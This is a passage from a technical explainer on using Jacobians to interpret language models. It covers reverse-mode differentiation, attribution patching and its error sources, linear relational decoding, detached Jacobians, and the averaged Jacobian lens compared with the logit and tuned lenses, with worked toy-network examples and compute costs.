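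*Reverse mode* starts from an output. The slopes of the "cat" logit with respect to the final residual stream form the row (1, 0). Multiplying this row by J₂ gives (1, 0.5), the logit's slopes with respect to the activation between the layers. Multiplying that by J₁ gives (2.5, −0.1), its slopes with respect to the original activation. One *backward pass* finds the effect of every input to each layer on one output.

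Reverse mode is the method behind *backpropagation*, the standard way to train neural networks. Training requires the slopes of a single number, the loss, with respect to millions or billions of weights. Reverse mode computes all of these slopes in one pass, while forward mode would need a pass for each weight. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, attributes the general forward method to Wengert in 1964 and notes that many authors cite Linnainmaa's work of 1970 as the first published description of reverse mode.

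According to the survey, computing the full Jacobian of a function with n inputs and m outputs takes as much computation as n × c runs of the function in forward mode and m × c in reverse mode, where c is always below 6 and usually 2 or 3. Reverse mode needs more memory because it has to keep the activations of every layer until the backward pass reaches them, whereas forward mode can discard each one after use. The stored activations can be reused for any number of backward passes. *Checkpointing* saves memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest.

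The Jacobian from an activation to the final residual stream is square, so forward and reverse mode should need the same number of passes to compute it. Reverse mode needs fewer passes when there are many starting points. A forward pass traces one change, made at one layer and position, while a backward pass gives the slopes of one chosen output with respect to every earlier layer and every position. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 backward passes therefore give the matrices for all the layers.

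Stopping at the final residual stream also saves work. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 passes, one for each logit, but the unembedding matrix can turn the 4,096 rows into slopes for every token afterwards. If only one token matters, one pass is enough. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, writes the direction that most raises the logit of a token v as

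Jᵀ(g ⊙ W_U[v])

where W_U[v] is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, g contains the learned weights of the final normalisation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The expression treats the scale that the normalisation divides by as fixed, although a real change to the activation would shift it a little. In the one-neuron network, which has no normalisation, the formula gives (3, −0.2) for "dog", the gradient of its logit.

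A backward pass can start from several positions at once, but it then returns the sum of their slopes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this to run only one pass per dimension. Each pass starts from one coordinate, taken at every position, so the result for an activation adds up its effects on its own position and all later ones. Computing the effects on each of a prompt's 128 positions separately would take 128 times as many passes.

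*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares the time taken by one pass and by thousands, using a prompt that asked for the translation of a French sentence. Running the model forward took 0.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. Computing the slopes of one output quantity with respect to every input token took 1.4 seconds, and computing a measure that needs the full matrix took 153 seconds.

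The effect of one particular change u is the product J u, which forward mode computes directly, without the full matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) obtains it from reverse mode instead, by differentiating twice. The first backward pass gives Jᵀw for an arbitrary list of output weights w. The dot product of Jᵀw with u is linear in w, so differentiating it with respect to w gives J u. The number of passes doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the fastest attention code doesn't support second derivatives.

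If a rough summary of the Jacobian is enough, random numbers can reduce the number of backward passes. *Q-WAM* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, estimates how strongly each direction in an activation affects an output of 448 numbers. It starts each backward pass from a random mixture of the outputs and averages the results, using 12 passes per input instead of the 448 needed for an exact calculation. The average estimates JᵀJ, which determines the singular values and their input directions. JᵀJ doesn't show which output each direction affects, so this method couldn't match directions with words.

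The full matrix can be computed even for very large models, because a computer can process many backward passes as one batch. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports doing this for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters and activations of 6,144 numbers. Batches of 64 reduced the 6,144 passes to 96, and each prompt took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 graphics processors. The Jacobian lens averages over many prompts, and processing 250 of them took two of these machines 18.6 hours each.

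## Jacobians measured on single prompts and single relations

Many questions about a single prompt need only one backward pass, not thousands. One common question is which parts of a model are responsible for a particular answer. *Activation patching* tests this directly, using two prompts that differ in one detail. Researchers run the model on both, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". If copying one activation changes "John" back to "Mary", that activation carries the information about who gave the bag.

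The drawback is that each copied activation requires its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* replaces all those forward passes with the first-order approximation. Let a be an activation in the second run, a′ the matching activation in the first run, and g the gradient of the score of interest at a. In the example, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then

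effect of replacing a with a′ ≈ (a′ − a) · g

One backward pass gives g for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every replacement. Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000-fold for GPT-2 XL, with a prompt of 100 tokens and a separate test for each *attention head* at each position. (An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own attention weights.)

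The formula is the same as for a small change, but a replacement may be large. Nanda found the estimate decent for the output of a single head and bad for a whole residual stream. It can fail completely in the one-neuron network. At h = (0.5, 2) the neuron is off, so the gradient of the "dog" logit with respect to h₁ is zero, and so is the estimate for any replacement of h₁. But replacing 0.5 with 1.5 switches the neuron on and raises the logit by 2.1.

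Softmax attention has similar flat regions. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first position then gets 99.75 per cent of the attention weight. If the replacement makes the scores equal, that weight drops to 50 per cent, but the slope predicts a drop of only 1.5 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues found many important activations that the estimate had missed in this way. They fixed most of these cases by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards, which took less compute than two extra forward passes.

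They also found errors from cancellation. Suppose an activation raises a logit by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a net effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the reduction by 10%, it estimates the net effect as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce these errors, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the routes through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

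A correctly computed slope can also mislead, because a slope of zero for an attention score doesn't mean that the model can do without the information at that position. If two earlier positions hold the same information, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output, so the output's slope with respect to either position's attention score is zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the slope for a score can be close to zero even when the slope for the corresponding attention weight is large.

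How large are the errors in practice? *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and real effects and finds a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice too large on average. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest real effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. They then added the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the replacement minus the original and H is the Hessian, either in one step or in five smaller steps along the way:

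| Model and task | First order only | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, swapped names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, swapped names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, swapped names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia the replacement was so large that one second-order step made the estimate worse. The last row is harder to explain, because its error barely shrinks even though adding up slopes over ever smaller steps must eventually give the exact effect. Either the score changes very abruptly along the path or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

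Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the replaced activation. Zhang and Wang also tried a correction based only on the curvature of the neuron itself, and the error rose above 750 per cent. Such errors can change which parts of a model a researcher examines. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th in the estimates. Researchers usually rank all components with attribution patching and then run real replacements for those at the top. This catches components whose effects were overestimated, but misses those ranked too low to be tested.

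### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use nearly the same product to draw a map of how a model reaches an answer. They first train a substitute for the MLP blocks, built from a large number of *features*. Only around a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them match a recognisable concept. In the resulting *attribution graph*, the arrow from one feature to another has the weight

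(activation of the source) × (slope of the target's input with respect to the source)

This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement, apart from the sign. The slope comes from a Jacobian that treats the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps and the MLP outputs as constants. With these held fixed, the remaining paths between features are linear, so within the graph the values on the arrows pointing to a feature add up exactly to its input.

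For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows three main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the first letter of each word. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method leaves out because it holds the attention weights constant. The exact sums therefore don't guarantee that the graph describes the model's real mechanism. To test whether it does, they changed features in the model and compared the effects with the graph. The two mostly agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

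### Jacobians for one relation

A Jacobian can also stand in for a whole step of reasoning, such as going from a musician to an instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at prompts like "Miles Davis plays the", to which the answer is "trumpet". They took the activation s at the last token of the subject's name, in an intermediate layer, and the final activation F(s) from which the model predicts the answer. For each of eight subjects sᵢ they computed the Jacobian Jᵢ of F. Averaging the eight first-order approximations F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) gives

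F(s) ≈ W s + b

where W is the average Jacobian and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. In practice W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to the next, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J. They blame the normalisation steps, which don't pass on changes of scale. If β is too small, the constant part dominates and the formula gives much the same answer for every subject.

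"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a linear formula built from GPT-J's Jacobians on 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, and counted a prediction as faithful if its top token matched the model's own. The formula was faithful for a majority of subjects in 48 per cent of the relations. It also did better than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. This makes sense because each example gives the regression one input and one output, while a Jacobian contains the slopes in every direction. For the relation between a company and its CEO, however, no method tested was faithful for more than 6 per cent of subjects, even though GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly.

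Inverting W gives a way to change the model's answer. To make the model say "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues subtracted the final activation for Miles Davis from the one for Cat Stevens, multiplied the difference by an approximate inverse of W, and added the result to s. They used an approximate inverse because an exact one would magnify the directions with tiny singular values. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula correctly predicted the model's answer.

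The same formula can show that an activation contains a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice stated a false fact, such as that Oslo is the capital of England, and then asked about it. The model ranked the true answer first in 2 per cent of 11,891 prompts. When they applied the relation's W and b to the activation at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54 per cent.

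A later paper, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, finds the same spread in the newer model OLMo-3-7B, with faithfulness of 87.5 per cent for a country's capital and 7.5 per cent for a person's father. It also tests Jacobians computed from a neutral prompt that names no relation, "[subject] is known for". The higher these Jacobians ranked the model's answers for a relation's subjects, the more faithful the relation's own formula tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Much of the difference between relations therefore seems to depend on what the subject's activation already contains before the prompt names a relation.

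Some high scores overstate how well the formula works, because only the first token of the answer counts. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University", so a formula that always produced that word would look faithful for more than half of them. The constant b isn't always necessary. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that for relations between forms of a word, multiplying by the average Jacobian alone works nearly as well.

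### The detached Jacobian

In the one-neuron network the Jacobian does more than predict changes. At h = (1, 2) its rows are (1, 0) and (3, −0.2), so

J h = (1, 3 − 0.4) = (1, 2.6)

which is the network's whole output. This works because the network has no constant terms. If the neuron computed max(0, h₁ − 0.4h₂ + 0.1) instead, the output would be (1, 2.9), but J h would still be (1, 2.6).

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extends this to real models, whose smooth activation functions and normalisation steps normally break the equality. One common activation function is x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 1 its value is 0.731 and its slope is 0.928, so the slope times x doesn't equal the value. If σ(x) is held fixed at 0.731, the function becomes 0.731x, and the slope times x equals the value exactly. Golden also holds fixed the attention weights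 and the number that each normalisation divides by. The result is the *detached Jacobian*, one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's input vector by its matrix and adding up the results gives the final activation.

Golden reports this for six model families, with sizes up to Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. Golden's later workshop paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian gave outputs far from the correct ones.

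The tiny errors confirm the algebra but are weak evidence about how the model works, because many matrices can reproduce a single output. In the one-neuron network, the matrix with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.52, 1.04) also turns (1, 2) into (1, 2.6). If h₁ rises to 1.1, the network and its Jacobian both give (1.1, 2.9), but the other matrix gives (1.02, 2.65).

The detached Jacobian has a related problem, because its entries aren't the model's real slopes. At x = 1, the fixed version of the curve above rises by 0.731 per unit, while the real curve rises by 0.928. At x = 2, the real value is 1.762, while the ordinary first-order approximation predicts 1.659 and the fixed version predicts 1.462. So the matrix that reproduces the output exactly at one input is worse than the ordinary Jacobian at predicting the output at a nearby input. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at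 the input where it is computed, and that it changes greatly a short distance away.

Even correct slopes wouldn't be enough, because the one-neuron network's slopes change when its neuron switches off. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* that networks of this kind, whose only nonlinear step is max(0, x), have an exact first-order expansion, but the weights of its terms depend on the input. For other networks, the expansion leaves a remainder, and adding higher derivatives doesn't generally eliminate it.

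The detached Jacobian breaks down a single prediction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden computed the singular vectors of each token's matrix and looked up the words nearest to them. The main output directions matched words such as "most" and "first", and the main input directions matched words of the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". Across 100 short phrases, the matrices had a very low *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For the first token it averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so a single direction accounts for nearly all of the sum.

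Golden also used the matrices to steer models. When the matrix from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" was mixed into a run on "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, on a prompt about visiting Arizona, continued with a plan to hike a Grand Canyon trail that it called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Golden takes this as a sign that the matrices capture real concepts. But a matrix with one dominant singular value sends almost every input in the same output direction, so adding one fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector might work just as well. The three examples in this pilot can't separate this simpler explanation from Golden's.

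### Jacobian Scopes

Another use of a single-prompt Jacobian is to find the words in the prompt that a prediction depends on. Liu and colleagues start from the Jacobian Jₜ of the final activation with respect to the input vector of token t. They pick a direction v in the final activation and define the token's influence as the length of vᵀJₜ. This is the furthest that a small change to the token's vector can move the final activation along v, per unit of change. One backward pass gives the influence of every token. The choice of v determines what the influence is about:

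| Method | Direction v | Measures influence on |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | the unembedding row of a chosen token | that token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | the direction in which a small step changes the probabilities most, by KL divergence | the whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | the direction of the final activation itself | the model's confidence |

The last row works because lengthening the final activation multiplies all the logits by the same factor. In the one-neuron network, doubling logits of 1, 2.6 and 1.6 raises the probability of "dog" from 64 to 85 per cent.

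In one example, LLaMA 3.2 1B described a person as either liberal or conservative. Semantic Scope traced "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". An influence is a length and has no sign, so it shows that the logit for "liberal" is sensitive to "Columbia", but not whether "Columbia" makes "liberal" more likely.

An influence also describes the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, but a user would want to know what happens when the word is removed. Liu and colleagues checked this by replacing the most influential 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models and two datasets, with 1,000 test passages. For LLaMA 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the combined score was 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, 1.30 for Semantic Scope and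 1.32 for both of the others, so the slopes do find words whose removal matters. An older, simpler method that multiplies each input vector by its gradient scored 1.28, so the new choices of v add little here. They helped more in some models, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B, where Temperature Scope scored 1.86 and the older method 1.72.

### General effect and use in context

All these methods can find candidates for what matters on a given prompt, which researchers can then test with real replacements. Working out what a direction in an activation means is harder from a single prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that a single-prompt Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a concept with how that concept is used in the current context.

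On a prompt that asks for a country's capital, a small step along a direction that stands for Italy might raise the logit of "Rome" by 3 and the logit of "Italy" by 0.5. On a prompt that asks for the currency, the same step might raise "euro" by 3 and "Italy" by 0.5. Each set of slopes is correct for its own prompt, but someone who measured only the first prompt and named the direction after its largest slope would call it "Rome".

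Averaging doesn't help if the prompts all use the concept in the same way. Hernandez and colleagues average their Jacobians over subjects but keep the relation fixed, so a matrix for capitals would still turn Italy into "Rome". They wanted this because they were studying the relation. Finding the smaller but steadier effect on "Italy" would require averaging over prompts that use the concept in many different ways.

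## The Jacobian lens: averaging over many prompts

The Jacobian lens takes that average over ordinary text. In the Italy example, two prompts are too few to show the steady effect, because "Rome" and "euro" each average 1.5 and "Italy" only 0.5. But if twelve prompts used the concept in twelve ways, and each raised a different word by 3, each of those words would average 0.25, while "Italy" would still average 0.5. If all the uses are equally common, "Italy" leads once there are more than six.

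The prompts don't have to mention Italy. A Jacobian contains the effect of a small step in every direction, including directions the prompt hardly uses, so one set of unrelated passages can be used for every word in the vocabulary. This works only if a step along a given direction tends to favour the same words in most contexts. Calculus doesn't guarantee that, though *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses when the averaged matrix comes close to the best linear readout.

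### The matrix and the readout

For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues define

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, over t, and over t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at the source position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the target position t′, which is t or later. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, J_ℓ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of averaged slopes, and each layer has its own table.

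The lens reads an activation h_ℓ as follows:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ replaces all the layers above ℓ. Its output then goes through the model's own final normalisation, unembedding matrix W_U and softmax, which give every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers usually look at the top few tokens.

The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, and these rows are the *lens vectors*. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with the activation. To examine a single token, one can therefore compute one dot product and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

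The normalisation divides J_ℓ h_ℓ by its overall size, which affects all tokens equally and so leaves their order unchanged. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) therefore includes these weights in the lens vectors. The resulting vectors follow Gangloff's formula for the direction that most raises a token's logit, but with the averaged Jacobian instead of the Jacobian from one prompt.

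### Averaging in the one-neuron network

In the one-neuron network, the first row of the Jacobian is always (1, 0). The second row depends on whether the neuron is on:

| Second row of the Jacobian | per unit of h₁ | per unit of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| at (1, 2), neuron on | 3 | −0.2 |
| at (1, 3), neuron off | 0 | 1 |
| average | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The averaged matrix therefore has the rows (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.4). Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the lens vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (1.5, 0.4) for "dog" and (0.5, 0.4) for "car".

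We can read a new activation, h = (1, 0.5), by applying the unembedding matrix to it directly, as if the remaining layer did nothing. We can also multiply it by the averaged matrix before unembedding it, which gives (1, 1.7). The network computes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in its neuron and adds 2.4 to h₂, so its final residual stream is (1, 2.9).

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| unembedding h directly | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
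| averaged Jacobian first | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| the network's own logits | 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

With the averaged matrix, "dog" replaces "cat" in first place, matching the network's output. The matrix still underestimates "dog" and puts "cat" ahead of "car", because the neuron was off for one of the two prompts and so counts at half strength. For this activation, the Jacobian at (1, 0.5) would have given the exact logits.

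The averaged matrix can also rank the wrong word first. At (1, −2) the network's logit for "dog" is 3.4, but the matrix gives 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, which puts "dog" below "cat". Both prompts used for the average had positive values of h₂, and their average slope of 0.4 has the wrong sign here. An average can mislead on activations that behave differently from those in the text it came from.

### What a high score means

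Suppose we add a tiny multiple of h to the activation at layer ℓ, at one position in each of many unrelated passages. Up to a constant factor, J_ℓ h is the average resulting change in the final residual stream at that position and all later ones. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation that runs on a Mac, reads some activations in almost exactly this way, without building the matrix. It adds and subtracts a small multiple of h at every position of its passages and compares the two results.

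A token scores highly if its logit would rise in those passages, at the position of the change or later. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top tokens as words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, averaged over many contexts. This differs from predicting the next word. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top token in layers 22 to 24 was "spiders", which would make no sense after "has". At layer 25, the readout shifted towards words such as "legs" and "claws".

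Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." As the model counted, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Both examples are easy to interpret because we already know what the model is doing.

A score can also mislead in several ways. The lens multiplies the whole activation by slopes that describe tiny changes, so it assumes that these slopes hold all the way from zero to h. This assumption can fail quickly, as we saw in the one-neuron network. A high score also reflects what the activation would do in other texts, so the model may not use the concept on the current prompt. Finally, some token always ranks first, even when the activation contains nothing readable. Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

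The lens is also limited by the vocabulary, because each lens vector belongs to one token. A concept whose name takes several tokens has no lens vector of its own. It may show up through related words, or through a fragment of its name that also begins many other words.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens*, in the first row of the table above, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation. This is the same as setting J_ℓ = I, so it needs no fitting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The logit lens would be exactly right if the remaining layers added nothing, and it is often reasonable near the end of a model, where layers pass on much of a change unaltered.

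In earlier layers, the same concept may lie along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix expects. The documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software describes representations as possibly rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a matrix A_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between this readout and the model's final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows a passage on which the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, while the tuned lens does.

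The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both put a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but they can learn different things from the same prompts. In the one-neuron network, the activations (1, 2) and (1, 3) lead to the final residual streams (1, 2.6) and (1, 3). The map

h ↦ (1, 1.8 + 0.4h₂)

reproduces both exactly, so a tuned lens could settle on it. This map ignores h₁, which was 1 in both examples. If h₁ falls from 1 to 0 while h₂ stays at 2, the network's logit for "dog" falls from 2.6 to 2, but the map's reading doesn't change. The averaged Jacobian has a slope of 1.5 for "dog" with respect to h₁, even though h₁ never varied, because a derivative measures what would happen if it did.

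Real training data vary in far more ways than this, but the same problem arises whenever two features nearly always occur together. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational rather than causal, and report that the lens tends to "skip ahead" to the model's eventual output. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix A_ℓ had almost no effect. Without its constant vector, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens, so its better predictions there came from adding that same vector to every activation.

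The Jacobian lens has no constant term. Hernandez and colleagues needed one, the b in their formula W s + b, to predict the answer for a given relation. Leaving out the constant makes the Jacobian lens a worse predictor of the output, but every score then comes from the activation.

### Computing the average

For one prompt, the algorithm in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* works like this:

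1. Run the model forward and keep the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final residual stream, add up its values over all positions, and run a backward pass from the sum. This gives the sum's slopes with respect to every activation.
3. At each layer, average the slopes over the source positions. The result is one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat for every other coordinate.

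The last step is to average the matrices of all the prompts. (Positions before the source add nothing to the sum.)

The pseudocode differs slightly from the formula because it adds up the targets instead of averaging over them. The released code, *jacobian-lens*, also uses the sum. According to its documentation, it adds up the contributions of the target positions and then averages over source positions.

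A prompt with three positions has six pairs of source and target, because the first position has three targets, the second has two and the third has one. Averaging over all the pairs gives each a weight of 1/6. Summing over targets and then averaging over the three sources gives each pair a weight of 1/3, so the whole matrix is twice as large. With S positions, the sum is (S + 1)/2 times the average. The normalisation removes this factor, so the readout is the same either way. The factor does change the length of the lens vectors, so anyone who adds one to an activation has to know which version they are using.

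*JLence* contains a check that confirms the factor. At the final layer, an activation affects only its own position, and its Jacobian is the identity matrix. Only S of the S(S + 1)/2 pairs contribute, so the pair average should be the identity multiplied by 2/(S + 1). The code produces exactly this, whereas the sum would give the identity itself.

The formula could also mean averaging over each source's targets first and then over sources, which would change the result. In the three-position prompt, the single pair for the last position would then get a weight of 1/3, and each of the three pairs for the first position would get 1/9. This version would give more weight to the immediate effects of late positions. Summing over targets also gives long prompts more influence than short ones, since their matrices are larger, but this hardly matters if nearly all the prompts have the same length.

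According to *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, the released code skips the first 16 positions and the last one, both as sources and as targets, although the model still processes those tokens. A prompt of 128 tokens therefore has 111 usable positions and 6,216 source-target pairs, and the lens never measures an effect more than 110 tokens ahead. Only 111 of those pairs have the same source and target position, so small effects on many later tokens can outweigh the effect on the next word.

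Mistakes in such details are hard to notice. The page for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. In one, the code used the residual stream entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The resulting lens matched a published one with a *cosine similarity* of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The mismatch was small enough to be mistaken for noise, but the corrected code reached 0.998. *jspace-lenses* reports a similarity of 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the layer, between its own implementation and a published lens for Pythia 70M, so the two could really differ.

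### Design choices and their effects

Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of the lens on Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often the top tokens included a known *intermediate concept*, which the model must work out to answer but which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also measured how much the model's output changed after *ablation*, which removes an activation's component along the concept's lens vector. The results were fairly consistent across variants, with a few small differences.

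The formula uses the final layer as its target, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the penultimate layer. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the probabilities of the next token. Targeting the penultimate layer, with the ordinary mean, slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts. This choice skips the last layer, as the logit lens would. The released code lets users choose the target, as the fitting script in the Hugging Face collection *jacobian lens* shows, so two lenses for the same model may have different targets.

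**Attention.** On Sonnet 4.5, holding the attention weights fixed during the backward pass sometimes made ablation more effective.

The default lens mixes effects on the current position with effects on later ones. A "self-only" version keeps only the effects on the current position, and a "future-only" version keeps only those on later positions. This choice of target positions seems to matter more than the other choices. The self-only lens recovers intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the default lens's advantage on that test comes from later positions. This makes sense for a concept like "spiders", which the model might mention in a later sentence but not as the next word.

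A few positions or prompts can have Jacobians so large that they dominate a mean. Taking the median of each entry prevents this, but it can also remove a real effect. If we add a third prompt at (1, 4) to the one-neuron network, where the neuron is again off, the mean of the second row becomes (1, 0.6), but the median is (0, 1). The median matrix is then the identity, so the lens is the same as the logit lens and no longer shows the neuron's effect. In a real model, many effects may occur only in a minority of contexts, and the mean keeps at least a trace of them.

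**Number of prompts.** The default is 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, from text similar to the model's pretraining data. Gurnee and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 1,000 and found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, with modest gains after that. According to the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, about 100 prompts are usable. With the released code's usual settings, even 10 prompts provide 1,110 source positions and more than 62,000 pairs. In Olmo 3 7B, lenses from two separate samples of 25 documents had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

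Gurnee and colleagues also tried leaving out the first several tokens of each prompt, or the positions where the next token isn't a word or number. Neither change meaningfully improved the lens on Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, leaving out the first tokens made a large difference. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* measured where the lens ranked the model's own top choice for the next token. In early layers, the median rank was about 8,320 with every position included, 1,937 without the first 16 tokens and 408 without the first 32. The lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and the logit lens still did better at this in every layer. But a twentyfold change from one setting is a good reason to check that setting on each new model.

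Some later variants change how the derivatives are computed. For example, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both the standard lens and an "R-lens" for several Qwen and Gemma models. The R-lens uses special rules for the normalisation steps and other parts of the backward pass.

### What it costs

The number of backward passes is the number of prompts times the length of an activation. With activations of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 prompts need about 4.1 million passes, and 10 prompts need about 41,000. Several machines can split the prompts and average their matrices at the end.

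A laptop can compute the lens for a small model. *jspace-lenses* includes a lens for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, computed from 40 prompts on an Apple M4 at about nine minutes per prompt, or roughly six hours in total. *JLence* computed the full matrices for Gemma 2 9B in about 20 minutes on an M3 Max, using far less text.

Fitting a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, took about an hour for four prompts on eight H200 graphics processors, or about 15 minutes per prompt. Inkling has more than twice as many parameters, but its fit took less than nine minutes per prompt on the same number of processors. Fitting time evidently depends on the model's design and the quality of the code as well as the model's size.

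For a single activation, the shortcut in *JLence* avoids most of this computation, because it needs only two forward passes for each passage. The size of the added change, or step, must be chosen with care. On Gemma 2 9B, a step of 0.1 gave an error of 0.5 per cent, but 0.01 gave 7 per cent and 0.001 gave 33 per cent. The error grew because the computer subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors distort the small difference between them. Without rounding, a smaller step should make the approximation better.

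Once the matrices have been computed, using them to read activations takes little computation. With activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, multiplying by J_ℓ takes about 17 million multiplications, and the unembedding takes about 410 million. The Jacobian lens therefore needs only about 4 per cent more computation than the logit lens at each layer and position. Checking 1,000 chosen words with stored lens vectors takes about 4 million multiplications, a hundredth of the number needed to score the whole vocabulary.

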